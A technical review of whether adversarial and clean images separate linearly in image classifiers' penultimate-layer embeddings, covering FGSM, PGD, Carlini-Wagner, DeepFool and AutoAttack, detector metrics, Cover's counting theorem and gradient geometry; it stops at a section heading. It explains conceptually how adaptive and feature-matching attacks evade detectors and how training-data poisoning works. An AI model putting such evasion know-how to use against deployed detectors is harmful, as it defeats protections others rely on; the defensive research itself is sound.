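# Linear separability of adversarial and clean images in the penultimate-layer embeddings of image classifiers

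## Adversarial images, embeddings and what a test of linear separability shows

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Someone who can inspect the network can usually find a change to the picture, too small to see, that makes the label wrong. The altered picture is called an adversarial image, and a picture that no attacker has altered is called a clean image. Many defences try to make the network output the right label despite the attack. Other work leaves the network unchanged and looks for traces of the attack in the vector of numbers that the network computes just before the label. Several groups report that adversarial and clean images lie in different parts of that vector space, and some report that a single flat boundary separates them. Other groups have built attacks that evade such detectors. Part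 of the disagreement comes from differences in what each experiment measured, so the terms need careful definition.

The penultimate-layer embedding of an image x is a vector, written h(x). Its length depends on the network. *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (Gorbett and Blanchard, 2020) worked mostly with 2,048 numbers per image, and *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) with 128. A final linear layer turns the embedding into a raw score for each class, the logit z_k = w_k·h(x) + b_k. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers that add up to 1, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), which people read as the network's confidence in each class. The output label is the class with the largest logit.

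The logits are linear in the embedding, so the classifier's decision boundaries in embedding space are flat. The logit for class j exceeds the logit for class y exactly when (w_j − w_y)·h(x) + (b_j − b_y) is positive, and every successful attack moves an embedding across one of these boundaries into another class's region. This does not by itself make adversarial images separable from clean ones, because that region also contains clean images of the other class. If an attack makes the network label a photograph of a cat "dog", the photograph's embedding is in the dog region, where the embeddings of real dogs are. Detection depends on whether it lies among them or off to one side.

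### How the standard attacks work

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. If a classifier gives an image x its correct label c, then an image x′ is adversarial when the classifier gives it a different label, its pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the distances in common use: L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one value. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each colour value may change by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. An attack is targeted if it aims for one chosen wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. All the attacks below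 except one component of AutoAttack are white-box, meaning the attacker can compute gradients through the network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such small changes to the large number of inputs. If a single linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. The total change therefore grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so moving each by a single step of 1/255 shifts the output by about 590 times the average weight. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

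The attacks optimise different objectives, so some move the embedding just across the boundary of the wrong class's region, while others move it far inside.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, takes a single step that maximises a linear approximation of the training loss L around x within an L∞ budget. The solution is x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L), which moves every value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. For logistic regression, this is exactly the most damaging change within the budget. For a deep network, the approximation gets worse farther from x, so the step can fail to change the label or can go far past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Goodfellow and colleagues got an error rate of 87% with ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

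The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. PGD takes the same steps from a random starting point near x and moves the image back inside the budget after any step that leaves it. Neither method stops at the class boundary. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y for the true class y, and its gradient is (p_y − 1)∇z_y plus the sum of p_i∇z_i over the other classes. Once some wrong class j has nearly all the confidence, the gradient is approximately ∇z_j − ∇z_y, so the remaining steps keep raising the wrong logit and lowering the right one. The embedding lands deep in the wrong region. In Gorbett and Blanchard's experiments, the PGD images had an average softmax confidence of nearly 100%, compared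 with 80% for correctly labelled clean images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that the result depends little on the starting point.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that works. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

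‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

A binary search finds the constant c, the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. The confidence setting κ is the lead that the target logit must have over every other. While the lead is below κ, increasing it lowers the term f. Once the lead reaches κ, f is constant, and only the distance term remains to pull the image back towards the original. The attack therefore settles at a lead of about κ, which in embedding space is a distance of κ / ‖w_t − w_i‖ from the boundary with the runner-up class i. At κ = 0 the image is only just misclassified, and any slight further change may restore the correct label, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. By raising κ, the attacker can move the embedding as far past the boundary as they like, but this requires a bigger change to the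 image. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) gives the formula for the untargeted version, which requires some wrong class to lead the true one by κ.

Some tables of results use the name "CW" for a different procedure. Ma and colleagues, for example, ran PGD-style steps on the logit gap inside a fixed L∞ budget. That attack does not minimize the size of the change, and how far it pushes an image into the wrong class depends on κ and the number of steps.

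DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also looks for a minimal change. At each round it treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the distance to every class boundary of that linear model, and steps to the nearest one. It stops when the label changes. Because it often converges exactly on the boundary, it multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image over. On small images its changes were about a fifth the size of those FGSM needed, and on ImageNet about a tenth or less. The embeddings of DeepFool images lie as close to the boundary as those of any common attack.

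AutoAttack is an ensemble that Croce and Hein built because authors of defences kept testing them with badly tuned attacks. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size;
- the same algorithm on a loss that divides the gap between two logits by another gap between logits, so that a network with very large logits cannot blunt the gradient;
- FAB, which searches for a minimal change;
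- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, here up to 5,000 times.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and for 13 of them cut the reported accuracy under attack by more than 10%. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses AutoAttack for scoring. Its mixture of attacks slightly complicates a study of embeddings, because two images labelled "AutoAttack" may come from different component attacks and lie at quite different depths.

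How far an adversarial embedding lies past the classifier's decision boundary affects how it can be detected. The top logit's lead is unusually small for an embedding just past the boundary and unusually large for a PGD embedding. A detector can use either signal, but a linear detector fitted to one kind of attack may misjudge the other. Detector transfer, meaning how well a detector trained on one attack catches images made by another, therefore has to be measured separately from accuracy on the training attack.

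### Linear detectors and how to score them

Two sets of vectors are linearly separable if there is a vector w and a number b such that w·h + b is positive for every h in one set and negative for every h in the other. The boundary, where w·h + b = 0, is a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not intersect. The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its members. A single adversarial embedding that equals a weighted average of clean embeddings therefore rules out exact separation.

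A linear detector is a pair (w, b) fitted to embeddings labelled "clean" and "adversarial", for example by a linear support vector machine (SVM) or logistic regression. It gives a new image x the score w·h(x) + b and flags the image as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise both the true-positive rate (the share of adversarial images flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of clean images flagged).

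The AUC is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, and it summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial image scores above a random clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%. At 100%, every adversarial image in the test set scores above every clean one, so the detector's direction w separates that set exactly, given a suitable threshold. At 0%, every adversarial image scores below every clean one.

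A detector with a high AUC can still be poor. Suppose the scores of clean and adversarial images follow two normal curves of equal width, and the AUC is 95%. At a threshold that flags 1% of clean images, the detector catches half of the attacks. Many studies therefore also report the detection and false-positive rates at one threshold; Gorbett and Blanchard give the false-positive rate at which the detector catches 95% of the erroneous images. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt two published detectors for CIFAR-10 and could reach a 70% detection rate only by accepting false alarms on 40% of clean images. False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Experiments tend to use equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but if one image in a thousand were adversarial,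 a detector that catches 95% of them with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 53 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### What the attacker knows, and two separate questions

The same 2017 paper classifies attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and looks for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector, usually by adding a term for the detector to the loss. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but does not have the trained copy, so they train a substitute and attack that, relying on the resulting images to fool the original detector too. An attack that ignores any detector is called oblivious, and one designed to fool both the classifier and the detector is called adaptive. Carlini and Wagner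 treat catching oblivious attacks as the minimum a detector should achieve, because the attacker is not trying to evade detection.

A feature-matching attack alters an image until its embedding resembles that of a chosen clean image, or the average embedding of a group of clean images. This moves the embedding towards the convex hull of the clean set, so the attack can defeat most separating boundaries even if the attacker doesn't know where any of them lie. Gorbett and Blanchard expected attacks on penultimate-layer features to break their detector.

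An experiment with an adaptive attack can answer either of two questions, which are easily confused in published accounts. The first is whether the defender's existing boundary still works. To test this, researchers keep w and b fixed, run the new attack and measure the AUC. The second is whether any linear boundary still separates adversarial images from clean ones. To test this, they train a new detector on the new adversarial images and evaluate it on further images made by the same attack.

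A trained detector can fail completely on adversarial images that are still linearly separable from clean ones. Suppose an attacker lowers the detector's score well past the threshold, until every adversarial image scores below every clean one. The detector's AUC falls to 0%, but the two sets are still linearly separable along the same direction, since changing the sign of w gives an AUC of 100%. A defender who retrained the detector would detect these images, but the attacker could then target the new boundary, or a score in the middle of the clean range, and so on. Security requires a single boundary that holds against every attack. That some boundary separates the images from each attack is a much weaker claim, though it is still of interest for understanding what attacks do to embeddings.

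### Why separating the training points proves little

Suppose a hyperplane separates a few hundred embeddings, half of them clean and half adversarial. If the embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, we might expect such a hyperplane to exist even if the labels had been assigned at random, though it would be surprising in two or three dimensions. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often randomly labeled points are linearly separable.

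His result concerns points in general position, which for N points in d dimensions means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces the argument, which counts the separable labellings by adding one point at a time. Take first hyperplanes through the origin in n dimensions. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways equals the count for the old points in n − 1 dimensions. Writing S(N, n) for the number of separable labellings,

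S(N + 1, n) = S(N, n) + S(N, n − 1).

The solution, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it, is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N − 1, k) for k from 0 to n − 1. A detector also has the offset b, so its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) gives the adjustment: with an offset, the count in d dimensions is Cover's count for d + 1. Dividing by the 2^N possible labellings gives the probability that a random one is separable:

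P = 2^−(N−1) × ( C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ).

The formula is easy to check for four points in the plane, where it gives (1 + 3 + 3)/8 = 7/8, or 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

The formula also gives the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin show at most d heads. If N is no more than d + 1, there are too few tosses to exceed d heads, so P is 1. At N = 2(d + 1) there are 2d + 1 tosses, and P is one half by symmetry. When d is large, P falls steeply around that point. With d = 128, P is about 99% at 223 points, 50% at 258 and 1% at 298. According to *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), if one keeps adding randomly labelled points, the expected number at which separation fails is about twice the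 dimension.

One test set of Ma and colleagues has 107 skin images, which with one attacked copy of each makes at most 214 points in 128 dimensions. For 214 points, P is the chance of at most 128 heads in 213 tosses, about 99.9%. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a Gaussian approximation that yields the same figure. A hyperplane that splits those 214 points without error is therefore no evidence of anything, since almost any division of them into two groups would have one. One of Gorbett and Blanchard's comparisons has 475 images that the classifier got wrong without any attack and 475 that it got right, which makes 950 points with 2,058 features each. If those points are in general position, P is 1, because every one of the 2^950 labellings is separable.

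Real embeddings are not random points, so they may not be in general position. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the formula is an upper bound for any set of points, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) adds that fewer labellings are separable when general position fails. If the 950 points lay exactly in a 300-dimensional flat subspace, d would effectively be 300, and a random labelling would almost never be separable. But if they only lay close to such a subspace, tiny deviations in the remaining directions would be enough to restore general position, because the count includes separations with arbitrarily thin gaps. A training procedure that permits very large weights can exploit those deviations. The training set for the same skin images, however, holds 426 pictures, or at most 852 points with their attacked copies. In 128 dimensions,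 the chance of separating that many random labels is practically zero, so a clean split would be informative.

Accuracy on held-out images, which are not used to train the detector, settles the matter in all these cases. Random labels may be perfectly separable on the training points, but a detector fitted to them scores 50% on new points. A detector that does well on new points has found something that adversarial images share. Gorbett and Blanchard use five-fold cross-validation, in which they train on four fifths of the data, test on the remaining fifth, and rotate. Keeping each clean image and its altered copy in the same fold is sensible, because it avoids testing the detector on near-duplicates of its training images. Held-out accuracy never proves exact separability, and even a perfect score on 214 independent test points is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of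 up to about 1.4%.

### Plots, curved detectors and the choice of clean images

Many papers illustrate separation with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. The mapping is non-linear, so a straight gap in the plot need not correspond to a flat boundary in the embedding. If clean embeddings fill a ball and adversarial ones form a shell around it, no hyperplane separates them, but a t-SNE plot may well show two distinct clumps. Conversely, two sets that overlap in 127 directions and differ by a small constant in the last one are linearly separable, yet their neighbourhoods mix and the plot shows a single cloud. Ma and colleagues describe their plots as showing features "almost linearly separable (after some non-linear transformations)". The qualification in brackets makes the claim much weaker, because a freely chosen non-linear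 transformation can make any two sets without a common point linearly separable.

The type of detector raises a similar difficulty. Ma and colleagues fed their 128 numbers to a random forest, a vote among many decision trees that each divide the space into boxes using thresholds on single coordinates. A random forest can enclose the ball in the example above, and so can an SVM with a non-linear kernel. Good performance from either shows that adversarial embeddings are distinguishable from clean ones, but not whether a flat boundary could separate them. Even a detector described as linear may not have a flat boundary in the embedding space. Logistic regression on a density estimate is linear in the density, which is a curved function of the embedding. Gorbett and Blanchard's linear SVM receives the 2,048 embedding values and the ten softmax outputs sorted by size. Because softmax and sorting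 are non-linear operations, the SVM's boundary is flat in the enlarged space of 2,058 features but slightly curved in the embedding space. A run without the ten extra numbers would show how much they contribute.

The choice of clean images may matter more than either. In Gorbett and Blanchard's main experiments, the clean set contains only images that the classifier labels correctly, while every adversarial image is by definition mislabelled. A detector can then succeed by recognising error or low confidence, without recognising attacks. This is not a problem for their purpose, which was to flag every kind of failure with one method, but it is a problem for a claim about adversarial images specifically. The remedy is to include clean images that the classifier mislabels. If the detector flags these as often as it flags adversarial images, it is detecting mistakes in general rather than attacks.

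Noisy images provide a further, though imperfect, control. Attacks and camera noise both change every pixel slightly, so a detector trained against clean photographs may have learned to spot any kind of disturbance. Gorbett and Blanchard tried one version of this control, replacing the usual clean set with blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images that the classifier still got right. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that random noise with zero mean has, on average, no effect along any given direction, whereas an attack aligns its changes so that they add up. Noise with the same budget per pixel will therefore tend to move the embedding much less than the attack does. A detector that distinguishes attacked images from these noisy ones may still be measuring only how far the embedding has moved. Ruling this out requires noise strong enough to move embeddings as far as the attack does.

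## Theory: why an attack displaces the embedding

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, traced an attack's gradient back to the embedding to explain why detectors catch adversarial medical images so easily. They then built an attack that evades the same detectors. Their gradient analysis gives the direction in which an attack moves the embedding, but it does not establish that a linear boundary separates adversarial embeddings from clean ones. In the simplest balanced case, this movement alone makes such a boundary impossible.

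### The gradient in a two-class network

Take a classifier with classes 0 and 1, and an image of class 0 that the attacker wants the network to label 1. The attacker lowers the cross-entropy loss for the target, L = −log p_1. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the target class and 0 for the other. Unit i of the embedding, h_i, feeds into the two logits through the weights w_i0 and w_i1, so the chain rule gives a gradient of p_0·w_i0 − (1 − p_1)·w_i1. The two probabilities add up to 1, so p_0 equals 1 − p_1 and the expression simplifies to

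∂L/∂h_i = (1 − p_1)(w_i0 − w_i1).

The factor 1 − p_1 is positive and the same for every unit, and the difference w_i0 − w_i1 is a constant of the trained network. The gradient therefore has the same direction at every step of the attack, and only its length changes. The attacker moves against the gradient, so the ideal change to h_i is proportional to w_i1 − w_i0. (One sentence of the 2020 paper has this sign reversed.)

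The direction is u = w_1 − w_0, which is perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. The theorem requires only a linear last layer and two classes, so it holds for photographs of cats and dogs as well as for X-rays. It also holds for any loss that depends only on the difference between the two logits, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

As the attack succeeds, the factor 1 − p_1 shrinks towards zero, which would slow plain gradient descent. BIM and PGD do not slow down, because they use only the signs of the pixel gradient, and a positive factor does not change those signs.

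Yao and colleagues checked the prediction on a classifier of fundus images (photographs of the back of the eye). They compared the change in each penultimate unit under attack with the difference between its two weights. They also compared the displacements from different attacks and from different iterations of BIM. Plots of both comparisons show similar directions. However, an attacked embedding becomes an outlier only if it also moves beyond the range of the clean embeddings.

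To measure how far an attack can shift a layer's activations, Yao and colleagues ran a "stress test". They replaced the attack's usual loss with the average activation of one layer, then used BIM to raise or lower that average as far as possible without changing any pixel value by more than 1/256. They ran the test on a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with fundus images and CIFAR-10.

| Activation layer | Fundus: raised by | Fundus: lowered by | CIFAR-10: raised by | CIFAR-10: lowered by |
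|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 45 | 0.540 | 0.107 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| 48 | 1.673 | 0.277 | 0.074 | 0.042 |

At layer 48, the average rose more than fivefold on fundus images, from 0.375 to 2.048, and about 40% on CIFAR-10, from 0.190 to 0.264. The gap between the two datasets also widens with depth. Image size may explain part of it, because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the same budget per pixel allows a larger total change in a larger picture. Yao, He and colleagues (2023) partly address this in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* by adding ImageNet and chest X-rays to the test. The medical features again moved further. The number of classes is still a possible explanation, since the fundus network has two and the natural-image datasets have ten or more.

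The stress test measures how far changes to the pixels can shift a layer's activations when the attacker aims only for that shift. An ordinary attack pushes the embedding along u, and the average activation might rise, fall or stay the same as a side effect.

### From pixels to the embedding

The theorem describes an attacker who can edit the embedding directly, but in practice attackers edit pixels. A small pixel change δ changes the embedding by about Gδ, where G is the Jacobian of h at that image, the matrix of rates at which each embedding unit changes with each pixel value. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient of the loss is −(1 − p_1)Gᵀu. A plain gradient step therefore moves the embedding in the direction GGᵀu, and the sign step of BIM and PGD moves it in the direction G·sign(Gᵀu). In general, neither direction is the same as u.

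Part of the theorem still holds, because each sufficiently small step moves the embedding towards the target class or leaves its position along u unchanged. The component of the displacement along u is proportional to ‖Gᵀu‖² for a plain gradient step and to the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Gᵀu for a sign step, and neither quantity can be negative. The component perpendicular to u is unconstrained. For example, if an embedding has two units, u = (1, 1), and GGᵀ is diagonal with entries 1 and 9, the second unit is three times as responsive to pixels as the first, and a plain gradient step moves the embedding along (1, 9), about 39 degrees away from u.

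The Jacobian also differs from image to image and from step to step, because different units are active. So the theorem's fixed direction does not guarantee a fixed displacement. The plots of Yao and colleagues are the evidence that, in the networks they tested, the Jacobian does not rotate the displacement very far from that direction.

### Attacks in opposite directions

An attack from class 0 to class 1 pushes the embedding along u, and the reverse attack pushes it along −u. This difference in direction matters a great deal for a linear detector. The positions in the following example are invented to illustrate the geometry.

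Let the horizontal axis run along u, with the classifier's boundary at 0. Clean images of class A sit at −1 and those of class B at +1. A strong attack such as PGD moves A images to +3 and B images to −3. Every adversarial embedding is then an outlier, but the clean images lie between the two adversarial groups, so no single threshold separates clean from adversarial. A threshold at 2 catches half of the adversarial images, and a detector that scores images by their position has an AUC of 50%.

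*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) measures such cases more finely by how much of one set a flat boundary can exclude while keeping all of the other. Here, a boundary that keeps all the clean images can exclude half the adversarial ones, but a boundary that keeps all the adversarial images can't exclude any clean ones.

No linear detector can exactly separate attacked images from their clean originals when the average displacement, m, is zero. The average score of the attacked images minus that of the originals equals w·m, and exact separation needs this difference to be positive. In the example, the displacements are +4 and −4, so m is zero and every linear detector gives the two sets the same average score. If the experimenter attacked only class A, m would be +4 and a threshold at 2 would separate the two sets perfectly. Attacks that all have the same target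 are therefore much easier for a linear detector to separate from clean images than attacks in both directions.

A hyperplane can still separate clean from attacked images in the balanced case if some other coordinate shifts the same way in both attacks. Total activation, the sum of the embedding's units, could be such a coordinate. Suppose it lies between 4 and 6 for clean images and equals 8 for attacked ones, whichever direction the attack took. The hyperplane where total activation equals 7 then separates the two sets exactly, regardless of position along u.

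An attack may raise the total because in many networks the embedding comes after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The attack can greatly raise the units that favour the target class, but it can lower the units that favour the true class only to zero. The stress test is consistent with this, since the average at layer 48 rose by 1.673 on fundus images but could not have fallen by more than 0.375. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary attacks raise the total by more than it varies between clean images.

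Minimal attacks such as DeepFool reverse this arrangement. They move A images to about +0.1 and B images to about −0.1, with clean images on either side, so again no single threshold on this axis separates adversarial from clean images. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) starts from this geometry and posits that adversarial images lie close to decision boundaries, whereas Yao and colleagues describe them as extreme outliers.

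The description in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* fits an attack that stops at the decision boundary, while the outlier account fits one that continues past it.

A minimal attack also changes the image less, so total activation may barely change. If it rises only to 5.2, it stays within the clean range of 4 to 6. The adversarial embeddings then lie inside the convex hull of the clean ones, so no hyperplane in these two coordinates separates them. The detector with a threshold of 7, which caught every PGD image, would miss all of these.

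### A proof that covers one pair at a time

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, claim a general theorem of linear separability. Their detector does not use embeddings. It computes 51 hand-built features from the pixels, mostly statistics of frequencies and of local changes in brightness. If an attack displaces the feature vector φ(x) by more than the variation within a class, the theorem runs, then some linear function f is negative on the clean image x and positive on its adversarial copy x′, or the reverse. The proof sets

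w = φ(x′) − φ(x) and b = −w·φ(x) − ½‖w‖².

Substituting gives f(x) = −½‖w‖² and f(x′) = +½‖w‖². The boundary is the plane halfway between the two points. Such a plane exists for any two distinct points, so the proof never uses the condition about variation within a class. The proof also gives a separate boundary for each image, while a detector needs one boundary for all of them.

The example above shows that the stronger reading is false. Each attack displaces its image by 4, while no class has any spread along the axis and the clean set spans only 2. For the A image that moves from −1 to +3, the construction gives f(x) = 4x − 4, whose boundary is at +1. Clean B images lie on that boundary, and the adversarial images at −3 fall on the clean side.

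A correct version of the argument needs a direction shared by all attacks. If every attack moves its image's embedding along the same unit vector v by more than the full range of the clean set along v, then every adversarial image lies farther along v than every clean one, and v separates the two sets. In the example, total activation rises by at least 2 for every image and the clean range is 2 wide, so total activation meets this condition only if every rise exceeds 2.

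The images that start at 6 rise by exactly 2, so they narrowly fail the condition. The two sets are still separable, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

*FeatureLens* does not test linear separability, because its three detectors (a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a small neural network and a set of boosted decision trees) all use curved or stepped boundaries. Their accuracy is at least 97.8% when the training and test attacks match, which shows that the features distinguish adversarial images from clean ones well in that setting.

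### More than two classes

With K classes the direction of the gradient is no longer fixed. Yao and colleagues show in the 2023 paper that, for a target class c,

∂L/∂h_i = Σ p_k(w_ik − w_ic), summed over all classes k other than c.

The mixture of weight differences changes during the attack because the probabilities p_k change. A unit is certain to keep a negative gradient, and so to be pushed steadily upwards, only if its weight to class c is at least as large as its weight to every other class. Barring ties, each unit has its largest weight for exactly one class, so on average one unit in K meets this condition for a given target class. With 2,048 units and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that is about two units. By the same formula, units whose smallest weight is to class c are pushed steadily downwards. Yao and colleagues tested the result on CIFAR-10 and found similar directions across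 attacks and iterations, but they examined only units that met the theorem's condition for a constant sign.

Opposite attacks cancel here too. If the attacker pushes images of class y along w_c − w_y and uses every ordered pair of classes equally often, the pushes add up to zero because each pair has its opposite. A linear detector again needs a shift that all the attacks share. The gaps between K logits depend on at most K − 1 directions, so in a ten-class network with a 2,048-dimensional embedding, such a shift could lie in the more than 2,000 remaining dimensions. But moving in them doesn't change the attacker's loss, so any shared shift there must come from the Jacobian.

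Research on neural collapse gives some evidence about where attacked embeddings land. If training continues well past zero error, the embeddings of each class tend to shrink towards their class mean, and the class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and separated by equal angles. For ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs and attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Untargeted attacks destroyed the regular arrangement. Targeted attacks, spread evenly over the classes, made the embeddings "leap" close to the target's class mean.

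Su and colleagues measure how close attacked embeddings are to the clean class means by angle, which doesn't depend on length. The attacked embeddings could therefore point in the same direction as a class mean and still be much too long, as the outlier account requires. If they landed exactly on the class means, no detector could distinguish them from clean embeddings that had collapsed to those means.

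Whether extra length helps a linear detector depends on where it is measured from. If attacked embeddings land at μ + r(μ_c − μ), where μ is the overall mean, μ_c is the mean of class c and r is above 1, they form a larger copy of the clean arrangement around the same centre. Their average is still μ, so no hyperplane separates them from the clean embeddings. If they land at rμ_c, stretched from the origin, their average is rμ, and all classes share a shift of (r − 1)μ. Provided that μ is perpendicular to the differences between class means, the score μ·h of an embedding h is the same for every clean mean and r times as large for every attacked embedding, so one hyperplane separates them. After a ReLU, stretching from the origin is a rise in total activation.

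In networks that Su and colleagues trained on adversarial images, clean and attacked embeddings form the same arrangement, but the attacked ones are more spread out. They also found that, in ordinary networks, class means from early layers still classify many attacked images correctly. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) compares an image's path through the layers with the path of the class centres, and a threshold on cosine similarity caught 80.28% of adversarial images in a network with compact classes. The early-layer finding may explain this result, because an image that starts near one class and ends near another has an unusual path, even if its final embedding looks ordinary.

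### Separable noises and separable poisons

Two other lines of work report linear separability in connection with adversarial attacks, but they separate different things. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a hyperplane in pixel space can separate adversarial noises, x′ − x, by class. Each noise has the class label of the image it came from.

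Zhang and colleagues' proof concerns a two-layer network f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx) with random Gaussian weights, where σ is the ReLU and the classes are y = +1 and y = −1. One gradient step produces a noise proportional to −yWᵀDa, where D is a diagonal matrix that marks the active hidden units. The vector v = −Wᵀa then separates the noises by class if aᵀWWᵀDa is positive for every image. In a simplified version, with D independent of the weights, aᵀWWᵀDa has mean ½ and variance 5/(4m) + 1/d + 2/(md), for m hidden units and d pixel values. With the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image and 10,000 hidden units, the mean is more than 20 standard deviations above zero. They extend the proof to the real dependence between D and the weights, and to networks whose weights have barely moved from their random initial values during training.

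For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a very small learning rate, a linear model fitted the noises perfectly throughout training and also did well on noises from test images. A learning rate 100 times larger weakened the separation, but the noises were still easier to classify than the images. A detector could not use this result directly, because it receives x′ but not x. The result also illustrates the difficulty described above, because the noises of the two classes lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane through the origin, so adding them to the images pushes the classes in opposite directions.

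The other line of work concerns data poisoning, in which someone adds small perturbations to training images so that a network trained on them performs badly on clean ones. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fitted linear models to the perturbations from several poisoning methods, labelled by class. Training accuracy was 100% for four of the methods and 91.5% for untargeted adversarial noise, compared with 49.9% for clean CIFAR-10 images. They attribute the poisoning effect to the network learning the easy pattern in the perturbations and neglecting the content of the images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on this work, using only linear classifiers to design poisons. However, *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) argues that linear separability is not essential to poisoning.

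Perturbations can be linearly separable without making the perturbed images separable. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) fitted logistic regression to the poisoned images themselves. Training accuracy was 99.79% for neural tangent generalization attacks, 76.12% for adversarial noise used as poison, and 48.75% for a method with autoregressive noise, barely above the 48.04% for clean images. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that for certain poisons the whole dataset becomes linearly separable by class once the images or the perturbations are large enough, and uses this to detect whether a training set has been poisoned. The test does not use penultimate-layer embeddings or look for a boundary between clean and adversarial images.

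## Experiments with linear detectors on natural-image classifiers

Detectors that use a network's late layers predate any test of a linear boundary on natural images. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) measured how densely clean training images surround a new image in the last hidden layer. They averaged exp(−‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖² / σ²) over the training images x_i of the predicted class, where σ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance. They combined this density with a measure of how much the network's output varies when units are randomly turned off, and fitted a logistic regression to the two numbers. Their harmless examples included noisy images as well as clean ones, so the detector could not succeed by flagging every disturbed image. Carlini and Wagner later defeated it with an adaptive attack.

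SafetyNet (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017), which Gorbett and Blanchard consider the closest approach to their own, applies an SVM with a Gaussian kernel to late-layer activations. Its score depends on how far an image's activations are from those of stored examples. Because this score is not linear in the embedding, SafetyNet can catch adversarial embeddings that lie on opposite sides of the clean ones.

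### A linear SVM on activations and confidence

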